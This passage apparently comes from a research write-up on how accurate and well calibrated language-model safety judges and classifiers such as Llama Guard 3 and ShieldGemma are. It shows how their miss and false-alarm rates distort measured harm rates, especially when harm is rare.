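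Recalibration can't fix either problem. Hu applied temperature scaling, which uses one number per model to make all its probabilities more or less extreme. This reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed neither the verdicts nor their order by confidence, so a reviewer working up from the least confident verdicts would have checked the same items.

That kind of review helped some judges much more than others. If people handled the least confident half of the verdicts, Gemma 2 9B's error rate fell from 17.3% on all verdicts to 8.4% on the remaining half. OLMo's error rate on the remaining half was still 24.7%.

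Four models built to detect harmful content raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because the benchmarks included kinds of harm that its policy doesn't cover.

A judge's errors can hide real differences between the models it scores. If a model's true rate of harmful outputs is $r$, and the judge has a miss rate $M$ and a false-alarm rate $F$, the measured rate is

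$$r(1-M)+(1-r)F$$

With OLMo as the judge, $M$ is 0.541 and $F$ is 0.098. The measured rate would be 10.2% for a model that is harmful 1% of the time and 10.5% for one that is harmful 2% of the time, so an evaluator would hardly notice the doubling. Evaluators can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates on similar outputs, but those rates varied between benchmarks.

When a harm is rare, even a very good judge may still flag more harmless replies than harmful ones. Suppose that a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. The measured rate would be about 11 in 10,000, and ten of those 11 flags would be mistakes. More efficient sampling of the kind Angell and colleagues developed wouldn't remove this error, because their estimate also depends on the judge's verdicts.

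The judge's calibration also depends on how common harm was in the data used to measure it. On a test where half the items are harmful, nine in ten of the items to which a calibrated judge gives a 90% chance of being harmful are harmful, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. In real use, where perhaps 1% of outputs are harmful, the same evidence gives a chance of about 8.3%, so an evaluator who used the judge's 90% unadjusted would overestimate the chance of harm more than tenfold.
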